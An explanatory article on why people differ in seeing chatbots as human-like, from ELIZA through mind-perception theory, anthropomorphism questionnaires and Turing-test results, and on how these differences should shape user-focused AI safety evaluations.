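# How judgments of AI human-likeness differ between people, and what that means for testing and deploying AI

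## What it means to see a machine as human-like

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and storms, and since the 1960s they have done it with computer programs that converse in ordinary language. The extent varies a lot from person to person. One person thanks a chatbot, confides in it and worries about hurting its feelings, while another treats it as a search tool. These differences matter for AI safety testing because anyone who writes a test has to make assumptions about the user, and may leave them unstated.

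### ELIZA and its users

The usual starting point is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who encourages patients to talk by turning their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that he chose this role because a psychiatrist is one of the few conversation partners who can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

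ELIZA matched keywords and substituted words. A script listed the keywords (about 50 in the largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried) and ranked some above others. The program scanned the typed sentence from left to right, swapped first-person and second-person words, so that "my" became "your", and picked the highest-ranked keyword. If a script ranked "everybody" above "I", the program would answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of repeating the sentence back. Each keyword had templates for cutting a sentence into pieces, and each template had patterns for building a reply from the pieces.

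In Weizenbaum's example, someone types "You are very helpful", and the program swaps "you" for "I" to get "I are very helpful". It first tries a template that requires the words "I remind you of", which doesn't match. It then tries one that requires "I are" with anything before or after it. This one matches and leaves "very helpful" as a separate piece. The program adds that piece to "What makes you think I am" and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same template matches, the program uses the next reply pattern in its list, which delays repetition. If it finds no keyword, it prints filler such as "Please go on" or reuses a fragment that it stored earlier from a sentence containing "my".

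The program's use of stored fragments could seem uncanny, like a therapist making a connection. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman types early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) points out that this was the only real continuity in the dialogue. Every other reply depended only on the line just before it, so readers who found the conversation smooth had supplied the other connections themselves.

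Weizenbaum's famous reports about ELIZA's users are very short. His 1966 paper has only one sentence about them, which reports that some subjects had "been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His 1967 paper adds the story of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He used his strongest language in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he recalls being startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved and concludes that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

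A handful of anecdotes is weak support for such a big conclusion. Weizenbaum reported no user count or comparison group, and he left no record of who responded this way and who did not. The early users were not a representative sample. They were students and colleagues whom he invited to his office and watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. By Weizenbaum's own account, he also told new users to imagine a personal problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of that role. So a user who confided in DOCTOR may have been deeply taken in, or may have been following instructions.

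The secretary's request is also ambiguous. It would make equal sense if she felt she was in a private conversation with someone or if she didn't want her boss to read over her shoulder. The published transcript is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Eliza Archaeology project has been unable to identify the young woman in it, whom later writers often confuse with the secretary. The project also found archive versions which suggest that Weizenbaum tidied the text and perhaps drew on several conversations. In a draft from March 1965, the young woman hopes to get along with her father, but the published version changes this to her mother.

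Weizenbaum knew which experiments he needed but never ran them. In his 1966 paper, he asked what someone who knows they are talking to a machine comes to believe about it through the conversation, and what difference the initial instructions make. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for this kind of research, and cites a detailed outline of planned experiments from the MIT archives. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person communication, but not how people interpret a machine. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose interests came closest to Weizenbaum's, never published his work on the subject. The word "some" is therefore the only information about how people differ in the most cited case of people seeing a mind in a machine.

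Still, the anecdotes gave the ELIZA effect its name. The effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of the text it produces, and many users of later chatbots would recognize it. It doesn't require stupidity, or even a false belief about what the program is. Shrager points out that the illusion depends on ordinary interpretation, the same process by which people find meaning in each other's half-finished sentences. The effect is also weak evidence about the program itself. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that a system is conscious under a range of theoretical stances, started from a probability of one in six for ELIZA and ended at 3 per cent or less under every stance.

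### Anthropomorphism and the two dimensions of mind

It helps to distinguish a machine's design from what observers attribute to it, which researchers often fail to do. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that people who study robots use "anthropomorphism" for both how human a robot looks and what observers read into it. They reserve the word for what observers infer, and treat human-likeness as a property of the machine's design. People can see nothing human in a robot that has a face, and can attribute intentions to a plain machine that wasn't designed to seem human.

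People who anthropomorphize the same machine can also differ in what kind of human qualities they attribute to it. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker thinks it is frightened, and another thinks it is politely making room.

Chatbots have no bodies, so the most relevant part of anthropomorphism for them is mind attribution, which means treating something as having mental states. A person can find a chatbot's chatty, slightly sarcastic manner very human without thinking it has any mental states. Human-likeness judgments are broader still, and include any rating or behaviour that shows how human a system seems to a person. They are evidence of how that person sees the system, not of what the system is.

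People attribute minds along more than one dimension. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people online to compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Respondents judged which character in each pair had more of a given capacity, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control. The researchers looked at which ratings rose and fell together across 18 capacities and found that two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. They called the capacity to feel "experience", which covered hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. They called the capacity to plan and act "agency", which covered self-control, memory, planning and thought.

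Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated the baby the opposite way, as able to feel a great deal but plan almost nothing. They gave Kismet moderate agency and almost no experience.

The distinction between agency and experience affects moral judgments. In the same study, respondents were more willing to hold a character responsible for wrongdoing the more agency they saw in it, and more reluctant to harm it the more experience they saw in it. Something similar could plausibly happen with a chatbot. A user who sees agency in it might let it make a decision about money, believing it has thought the matter through, while a user who sees experience in it might stay up late because logging off feels cruel. A designer who asks only "how human does this seem to you?" would get the same high score from both users and would not learn which problem to look for.

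### Why some people anthropomorphize more than others

The most influential account of why people differ is the three-factor theory, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out in *On Seeing Human* (2007). It explains the differences by what people know (one factor) and what they want (the other two).

The knowledge factor is called elicited agent knowledge. People have a lifetime of experience with being human and with other humans, and this knowledge comes readily to mind. When they encounter something unfamiliar that moves or talks, they therefore start by guessing that it is like a human, then correct the guess if they have a better model and make the effort to apply it. On this theory, young children should anthropomorphize more than adults because they have fewer alternative models, and people who know little about a technology should do so more than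 people who understand it. People low in need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) should also anthropomorphize more, since they are less likely to revise a first impression. A machine that resembles a person more closely should bring human knowledge to mind more strongly in everyone.

Weizenbaum held an informal version of this view. He opened the 1966 paper by remarking that explaining a program is enough to make its magic crumble. If so, his secretary, who had watched him develop ELIZA, should have been very unlikely to attribute a mind to it. Either her request for privacy had little to do with attributing a mind to ELIZA, or knowing how a program works does less to prevent such attributions than he thought.

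Effectance motivation is Epley and colleagues' term for the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing intentions to a thing is an easy way to make sense of it. The thought "the printer hates me" doesn't identify the fault, but it turns a series of paper jams into a pattern a person can anticipate. People with a strong desire for control should therefore anthropomorphize more, as should people who dislike ambiguity and want a definite answer quickly. The need for an explanation is also greater when a machine behaves erratically or when a person expects to deal with it again. Waytz and colleagues found some support for this account in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), where people whose computers gave them trouble more often were more inclined to describe the machine as behaving as if it had beliefs and desires.

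The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the wish for company. People who lack human contact can partly make up for it by treating a thing as a companion. Lonely people are therefore predicted to anthropomorphize more, whether their loneliness is long-standing or temporary, and researchers have since tested this on chatbot users.

The three factors can have opposite effects on the same person. For example, a software engineer may have a good alternative model of how chatbots work, but also a strong motive to ignore it because she has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. The theory doesn't specify how much weight each factor has, so it can't predict which effect will be stronger. It does suggest that a single fact about a user, such as age or technical training, will be a fairly weak predictor of how human-like that user finds a machine.

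Researchers distinguish trait anthropomorphism, a person's general readiness to see minds in non-human things, from state anthropomorphism, the same person's judgment of one system at one moment. One reason is that some influences on these judgments, such as need for cognition, change slowly, if at all, while others, such as loneliness, can change within a few months.

One reason for caution is that Epley and colleagues wrote in 2007 with gadgets, animals and gods in mind, none of which writes fluent paragraphs in the first person. A present-day chatbot probably brings knowledge about humans to mind in nearly everybody, and the 2007 paper could not address how much the two motives still add to that.

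### Social behaviour without belief

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people can treat a machine socially without seeing anything human in it, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) summarized a decade of their experiments under the heading "computers are social actors". In a typical experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance on the same machine, on a different machine or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, much as people do when a colleague asks them in person how a talk went. Yet participants in this line of research generally agreed that computers have no feelings and that it would be silly to be polite to one.

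Nass and Moon explained people's social responses to computers as mindless. A few cues, such as words on the screen, responses that depend on what the user does, and a job that a human would normally do, are enough to trigger social habits, which people follow without consulting their beliefs. If Nass and Moon are right, a questionnaire about whether chatbots have minds will miss much of the social influence that chatbots have, and a person's politeness to a chatbot is no evidence that the person sees a mind in it. The three-factor theory implies that testers should look for the people who attribute the most mind to machines, whereas the social-actors account implies that nearly everyone is susceptible, including people who find the idea of a sentient computer absurd.

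Later studies have somewhat weakened the social-actors account. Schechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, telling some that they were talking to a program and others that a person was typing in the next room. Those who believed they were talking to a person behaved markedly more interpersonally. Because the replies were scripted in both conditions, the difference must have come from what people believed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cues alone produce social behaviour. Evelien Heyselaar, in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), repeated one of the classic experiments about thirty years later and did not find the effect. One reading is that people stop applying social habits to a technology once it becomes mundane. If that is correct, they may eventually stop applying them to chatbots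 too, but the comparison is limited because desktop computers in the 1990s did not make conversation as chatbots do.

Both processes probably occur, so it makes sense to record both what people believe about a system and how they behave towards it, and to expect the two to conflict.

### From human-likeness to harm

People who worry about human-like AI usually fear that if a system seems human, people will trust it and therefore rely on it, and will be hurt when it is wrong. Trust here means believing that a system will serve one well, and reliance means acting on what it says. This concern dates back to the first chatbot. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and that there was a certain danger in this.

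His "perhaps" was well chosen. Each link in the chain is an empirical question, and each can fail.

A chatbot's warm, personal manner may lead one user to trust it and another to suspect its motives. Eun-Ju Lee, in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010), found that participants liked a computer more when it flattered them, but also grew suspicious of its feedback and became more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. Whether flattery made people warier therefore depended on how much attention they had to spare, so a test on alert, paid volunteers could miss how the same output affects tired or distracted users.

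Trust doesn't always lead to reliance either. Many people trust their doctor but don't take the medicine they are prescribed. People also rely heavily on calculators and satellite navigation without seeing them as human, so relying on a machine isn't evidence that someone has anthropomorphized it.

The last step, from reliance to harm, depends on how good the advice is and how serious the consequences are if it is wrong. The product is meant to be relied on when it is correct, but a user who relies on a wrong answer may waste ten minutes or suffer a serious injury, such as the loss of a kidney. Some harms can also occur without trust or reliance. For example, a user who becomes distressed because she believes that a chatbot is suffering has not acted on any advice and may not trust the chatbot.

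Each of these links may also vary from person to person, and they may vary independently. The group most inclined to see a mind in a chatbot could be more trusting than others, no different, or more easily unnerved. An evaluator who infers a risk of harm from a measure of human-likeness assumes that every link holds for everyone. It is much safer to measure outcomes as close to the harm as time and ethics permit.

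### Where a user enters a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system behaves in harmful or dangerous ways. Testers give the system input, record what it does, and score the result against criteria they fixed beforehand. Some evaluations have little to do with users, such as those that check whether a model can break into a computer network. But evaluations of possible harm to the person in the conversation always involve a user, even if nobody on the team has thought about who that is. If the testers don't specify one, the result holds for the typical user they have implicitly assumed.

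A test prompt can convey what kind of user is writing. Suppose a team wants to know how a chatbot responds to people who stop taking psychiatric medication. One tester writes, "Is it safe to stop taking antidepressants suddenly?" Another writes, "I stopped my tablets last week and I've never felt clearer. You're the only one who gets it." Both prompts concern the same medical question, but the first could come from a student writing an essay, while the second comes from somebody who has already stopped, may be unwell, and treats the chatbot as a confidant. Even if the chatbot passed a thousand tests with prompts like the first, the team would not know how it responds to prompts like the second.

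In longer tests, the user is also whoever holds the conversation. This may be a recruited volunteer, a professional tester, or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person. How the user approaches the conversation affects how the system responds. Weizenbaum noticed this early on with ELIZA, which gave a plausible imitation of a therapist while the user played the patient but quickly descended into nonsense when the user dropped that role. Current systems are far more robust, but they still base each reply on what the user has typed so far, so a tester who never confides anything will not see how the system treats people who do.

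Finally, a judge, who may be a person or another model, scores the result. The judge can score a response without knowing anything about its recipient (context-blind judging) or with that information (context-aware judging). "I'm always here for you" looks kind on its own, but it looks different to a judge who knows that the recipient has stopped seeing friends. Judges also differ in how readily they see a mind in the machine. Warwick and Shah, in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, examined Turing tests, in which a judge has to decide whether a conversation partner is a human or a program, and noted that people can reach quite different conclusions from the same data. A judge who finds a chatbot's warmth natural may pass a reply that another judge would flag as manipulative, and a team with only one of them can't tell from the score which one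 it has.

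## Choosing a measure, and what the measures show

An evaluator can measure how human a chatbot seems to someone by asking about the person's general tendency to see minds in things, having them rate the chatbot, letting them describe it in their own words, watching what they do when money is at stake, or reading what they typed to it. These methods can give very different results. In one study, three-quarters of the participants rated a chatbot as conscious, but almost none mentioned consciousness when describing it, so a team could have reported either result as what users think.

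### Questionnaires about a general tendency

The best-known measure of trait anthropomorphism is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). It has 15 scored items, each of which pairs one of five mental capacities with something from one of three classes: animals, technology and nature. A typical item is "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" Respondents answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), so totals run from 0 to 150. The table gives all 15 items in short form, with the answers of an invented respondent.

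| Capacity | Animals | Technology | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | fish: 6 | car: 0 | mountain: 0 |
| Intentions | cows: 7 | technology in general: 1 | wind: 0 |
| Emotions | cheetah: 9 | television set: 0 | environment: 2 |
| Consciousness | reptile: 8 | robot: 2 | ocean: 0 |
| A mind of its own | insect: 5 | computer: 2 | tree: 3 |
| Subtotal | 35 | 5 | 5 |

Her total is 45. Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024), in *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, gave the questionnaire to 128 psychology students and found a mean of 68.5 with a standard deviation of 25.6, so she is almost one standard deviation below the average student. (The comparison is rough. They also report a top score of 154, which shouldn't be possible.)

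But most of her points come from animals, and it is reasonable to think that a cheetah has emotions. Another person could also score 45 with 15 points for animals, 10 for nature and 20 for technology, four times her technology score. That difference matters to anyone studying chatbots, but the total doesn't show it. One remedy is to keep only the technology items, as *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* did with a version adapted for robots.

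The full questionnaire has 15 further items about qualities that aren't mental, such as how durable or lethargic an object is. These control items help to identify people who give high numbers to everything, but they are a crude check. In *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, they had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely the items in a scale go together, with a maximum of 1) of only .58, compared with .80 for the scored items.

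The IDAQ's documentation is patchy. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) credits it with nine of 13 quality criteria, and most of the missing ones concern things its creators didn't report, such as the full initial set of items. A more serious complaint is that the questions are strange. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* argues that many respondents will find it irrational to credit the ocean with consciousness, so the answers may miss real differences between them. For example, someone can rate every machine 0 and still get angry at a printer as if it were a person.

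The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire avoids some of these problems. Its 20 items cover everyday thoughts and behaviour, in childhood and now. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* gives the example of an item about wondering whether your computer slows down on purpose after you have shouted at it.

Trait scores predict very little about how a person will see a particular machine, which is their main weakness for an evaluator. *Who Sees Human?* reported that IDAQ scores predicted how much moral concern, responsibility and trust people extended to an agent, but later results are less encouraging. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robots as pets, the scores explained about 6 per cent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and about 4 per cent of the variation in how willing people were to have one as a companion. In *Predictors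 of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, a short version of the IDAQ did not significantly predict how human the fronts of houses seemed to people. A trait questionnaire can show whether a sample is more or less inclined to see things as human, but it is far too weak to identify which individual users will see a mind in a chatbot.

### Ratings and descriptions of one system

The established scales for state anthropomorphism mostly come from robotics. Phillips and de Visser list several, including the Godspeed questionnaire, in which people rate a robot on scales between opposite adjectives. They note that its anthropomorphism items mix how human a robot looks with what people attribute to it. Questions about looks make little sense for a chatbot, so chatbot researchers often compile their own items.

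*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Its Study 1 had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes using five-point scales, and the researchers counted the top two points as anthropomorphizing. By that count, 68 per cent found the chatbot humanlike, 75 per cent conscious, 78 per cent empathetic and 90 per cent intelligent.

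The same people also described what had made them feel that they were or weren't talking to a human. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (about 23 per cent). Fewer than 0.5 per cent, or at most five people, mentioned consciousness, although about 825 had rated the chatbot as conscious.

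Neither number measures how many people believe that GPT-4o is conscious. The rating scale introduced the word "conscious" to participants who might never have thought of it, and to someone who has just had a pleasant chat about cooking, it may mean little more than "attentive". The open question was about what made the chatbot seem human, so a person could be convinced that it was conscious and still answer that it was its speed.

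Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that practical features of the conversation drive anthropomorphism, not an illusion of sentience. Their data support this for what people notice in a short chat about food. Because the instructions prevented the chatbot from bringing up sentience, the data don't show what the same people would come to believe if it did.

The coding of the open answers was also unreliable. Two researchers independently labelled the answers of 100 participants using 38 labels. Their average agreement was 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled all 1,100 participants' answers. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels it found with the share of its labels that were correct, was 0.53 out of 1. Errors of this size could change the figure for conversation flow considerably, but the true number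 of mentions of consciousness, counted as five, is very unlikely to be in the hundreds.

Even a single survey question can give very different estimates of how many people find chatbots human-like. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked how human-like their interactions with chatbots typically felt, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 12.1 per cent answered "not at all" and 5.3 per cent "completely". The share of these regular users who find chatbots human-like is therefore 5 per cent if only "completely" counts, and 88 per cent if every answer except "not at all" counts.

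The UK sample also overrepresented chatbot users. Enock and Margetts matched it to the population on age, gender and region, but recruited it from an online panel, and 93 per cent of respondents had used a chatbot. An Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, put the figure for the public at 58 per cent in 2026.

The cut-off matters just as much in an earlier American estimate. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming had 300 US residents read a short description of ChatGPT and judge, on a scale from 1 to 100, whether it could have experiences. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 per cent attributed some possibility of consciousness to it and 33 per cent none. The headline overstates the finding, because the 67 per cent includes people who thought consciousness very unlikely but didn't rule it out.

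Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in human-likeness ratings between light and heavy users of AI. These results may well be compatible, since attributing consciousness to an AI is different from rating it as human-like, and only Schimmelpfennig's participants had just talked to the system they were rating.

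### How a short video changes the ratings

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how settled people's views about the minds of chatbots are by measuring whether a few minutes of information affected their ratings. They randomly assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and an explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

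The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, at 5.00 compared with 4.47, and emotional capacities at 2.15 compared with 1.62. Ratings of physiological capacities hardly differed, at 1.14 and 1.12. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, which suggests that viewers weren't just repeating what it had told them.

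These shifts are modest, and companion viewers still mostly denied that language models have emotions. But the videos were mild compared with a companion app's marketing, and participants watched only one, once. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, cite other evidence that people may form such judgments on the spot, so that their answers depend on framing and timing. An evaluation whose instructions call the system "your AI companion" may therefore raise the scores it is meant to measure.

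Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect, but ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen overall, from 5.58 to 5.22. Possible reasons include growing familiarity with chatbots and a change to a screening question, which now asked about use of language models instead of knowledge of AI. In either case, participants from an earlier year are a poor comparison group for a current product.

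The second experiment also tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time. Which video they had watched made no significant difference overall, but when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for all participants.

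The companion video changed what people believed about language models without making them rely on Theta more. Self-reported trust would have been a misleading substitute for a measure of reliance, because in the first experiment, viewers of the tool video reported more trust in the output of language models than viewers of the companion video did.

### What people do and what they type

As *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* points out, most research on anthropomorphism relies on what people explicitly report. Their behaviour is a useful check on these reports, particularly if Nass and Moon were right that people treat computers socially without believing that computers have minds.

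In their Study 2, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust by how many points participants sent to a chatbot. Each participant received 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and decided how many to send. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. For example, if a participant sent 40 points, the chatbot received 120. If it returned 60, the participant ended up with 120 points, and if it returned nothing, with 60. In the sample as a whole, participants sent no more points to a more humanlike chatbot, even though they rated it as more humanlike.

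An advantage of the game is that participants have something at stake when they answer. But a person who sends nothing may distrust the chatbot or may simply dislike gambling. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot would try to maximize its own points, which is an unusual thing to be told about an assistant. Someone could reasonably send it nothing for that reason and still follow its advice about a rash.

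Users' own messages are an attractive source because researchers can study them without asking questions that might influence what users say. The simplest measures are the number and length of messages, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used to gauge engagement. Counting references to mental states comes closer to measuring mind attribution. Pomareda and colleagues did this with students' descriptions of film clips, counting every word for what a character thought, wanted or felt, and separately scoring whether the description fitted the events. Their coders agreed well on the word counts, with reliabilities from .74 to .99. Agreement was much lower for the 38-label scheme, probably because spotting the word "wants" is easier than judging whether a comment is about authenticity.

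The film characters were people, so the scheme would need adapting for chat logs, where figures of speech are a bigger problem. People say "What do you think?" to ask for an opinion, but "I felt bad leaving you alone all weekend" is much harder to explain unless the user believes, or at least pretends, that the chatbot has feelings. A count that treats the two alike will mostly measure ordinary manners. It may not track trait scores either. In Pomareda and colleagues' study, the use of mental-state words did not correlate significantly with IDAQ scores.

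### Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline

Turing tests measure human-likeness differently, by whether people mistake a program for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56 per cent with the same instructions, which UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes as statistically indistinguishable from the humans' rate. Without the persona, the rates dropped to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

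In a Turing test against a real person, judges picked ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s, as the human 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 21 per cent. Yet on a rating scale, 68 per cent of Schimmelpfennig's participants called GPT-4o humanlike and 75 per cent called it conscious. The difference in tasks explains much of the gap. Judges in a Turing test look for signs of a machine and have a real person to compare it with, while Schimmelpfennig's participants knew they were talking to an AI and had no reason to try to expose it.

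ELIZA's score also shows that the test is an odd measure. ELIZA doesn't converse as well as GPT-4o, but its replies are short and evasive, and a judge who expects an AI to be chatty and helpful could easily take it for a bored human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had already found that ELIZA outperformed GPT-3.5, and took this as some support for the view that the test isn't sensitive to intelligence. Judges in that study recognized real humans as human only 66 per cent of the time, so a program would need only that score to match a person.

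The rate at which judges take ELIZA for a human has been fairly stable across formats. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had judges talk to one partner at a time, and 22 per cent of verdicts on ELIZA were "human", against 54 per cent for GPT-4. More time doesn't necessarily help judges. PsyPost reports that in a follow-up to the side-by-side test, with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time.

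Other recent tests give a wide range of results. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a game with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players, who were right 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when their partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test whose organizers had predicted that judges would beat chance because the model would struggle with the language and culture. In 36 games, 47 per cent of the final verdicts were correct and 44 per cent were wrong. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where humans and AI systems mixed in group chats, people were right 72 per cent of the time. A test's format and the instructions to the model seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

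*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a side-by-side test by Jones and Bergen in which 284 participants played eight rounds each and then completed a survey. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with age, self-reported knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use, which is a reason not to assume that experienced users can't be fooled. These characteristics could still affect mind attribution, because a judge can identify the machine correctly in every round and still feel that it has a mind.

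*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of how human a system seems in spoken dialogues. They averaged 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human judges, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several labelled nearly everything as a conversation between humans. Newer models may do better, but a team that wants to use one should first check it against human judges on the same conversations.

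### Faults to check for

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone gives the lowest possible answer, which leaves no room for differences to show. For example, Chen and colleagues' physiological items averaged about 1.12 on a scale that starts at 1, so at most about one answer in eight can have been above the minimum. An evaluator who compared lonely and sociable users on such items would probably find no difference, and that result would be meaningless. The IDAQ's item about a television set is prone to the same problem. An item also does little to separate people when nearly all of them agree with it, as when 90 per cent call a chatbot intelligent. A pilot with a few dozen people from the groups of interest is usually enough to detect either problem.

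Items that nearly everyone rates at the minimum still help to detect leading questions. Participants who give high ratings for reasoning and the minimum for bodily capacities are evidently not agreeing with whatever they read. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten attributes were all ones that people associate with humans, so their study lacks this check. Putting open questions before any rating scale that contains words like "conscious" also helps, as does reporting the whole distribution of answers instead of only the percentage above a cut-off.

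The trait scales are old enough that some items may now mean something different to respondents. When the IDAQ appeared in 2010, "the average computer" meant a machine for tasks like word processing, but a respondent in 2026 may picture ChatGPT. If scores on that item rise, people may have become more willing to attribute minds to things, or they may just be picturing something different. An evaluator can add items about chatbots, but then she can't compare her results with older ones and needs to check that the new items measure the same trait.

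The fault that matters most for comparing groups is a lack of measurement invariance. A scale is invariant when two people with the same underlying tendency give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. If one group reads "my computer is being awkward" as a joke and another takes it literally, their scores will differ even if both see the same amount of mind in computers. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* therefore used a nine-item version of the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, because its items are interpreted more consistently than the original's across people with different levels of autistic traits.

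Translation and age raise the same issue. In the study of house fronts, Germans averaged 38 out of 90 on the short IDAQ and Danes averaged 33. The gap could be real, or the two groups could have understood the items differently. Phillips and de Visser report that researchers have made a 12-item form of the IDAQ for children aged five to nine, which drops the free-will questions. A child's score on this form is not on the same scale as an adult's score on the original.

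### Matching the measure to the question

The best way to test whether a new voice or persona makes a product seem more human is to have users rate it right after a real conversation. Users should be randomly assigned to the old or new version, with everything else identical, including the introduction. The ratings should cover agency and experience separately, since the two can differ as widely as the cognitive and emotional ratings in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A team that also wants to know which feature is responsible can add open questions, and should have at least two people code the answers.

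A trait questionnaire is for describing the sample. It can show that hardly any of the volunteers readily see minds in machines, which would limit what the test can establish about people who do. It is best to have volunteers complete it a few days before the conversation, so that neither affects the other, and to report the technology items separately.

To study harm from bad advice, an evaluator needs a task in which the system is sometimes wrong and a record of whether people follow its advice. Chen and colleagues' Theta task is a good template, but the evaluator would have to replace its scuba diving trivia with the decisions the product will influence.

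Message coding suits products already in use, where interrupting people with a survey is impractical and the concern is gradual change over weeks. For example, a user might start by asking for recipes and later apologize to the AI for going to bed. Turing tests suit a narrower concern, that someone will use the system to impersonate a person. For that purpose, evaluators should give the model the most convincing persona they can write, because a fraudster will do the same and GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it had a persona.

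## Age

A team that considers only one difference between users will probably choose age. People usually assume that children and old people are the most easily fooled. The evidence mostly supports this for young children, as the three-factor theory predicts, but it is mixed for older adults. In one survey, older adults found a chatbot less human-like than middle-aged people did. In another, they were more willing than younger people to trust chatbots on health and the law.

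### Alive, thinking or feeling

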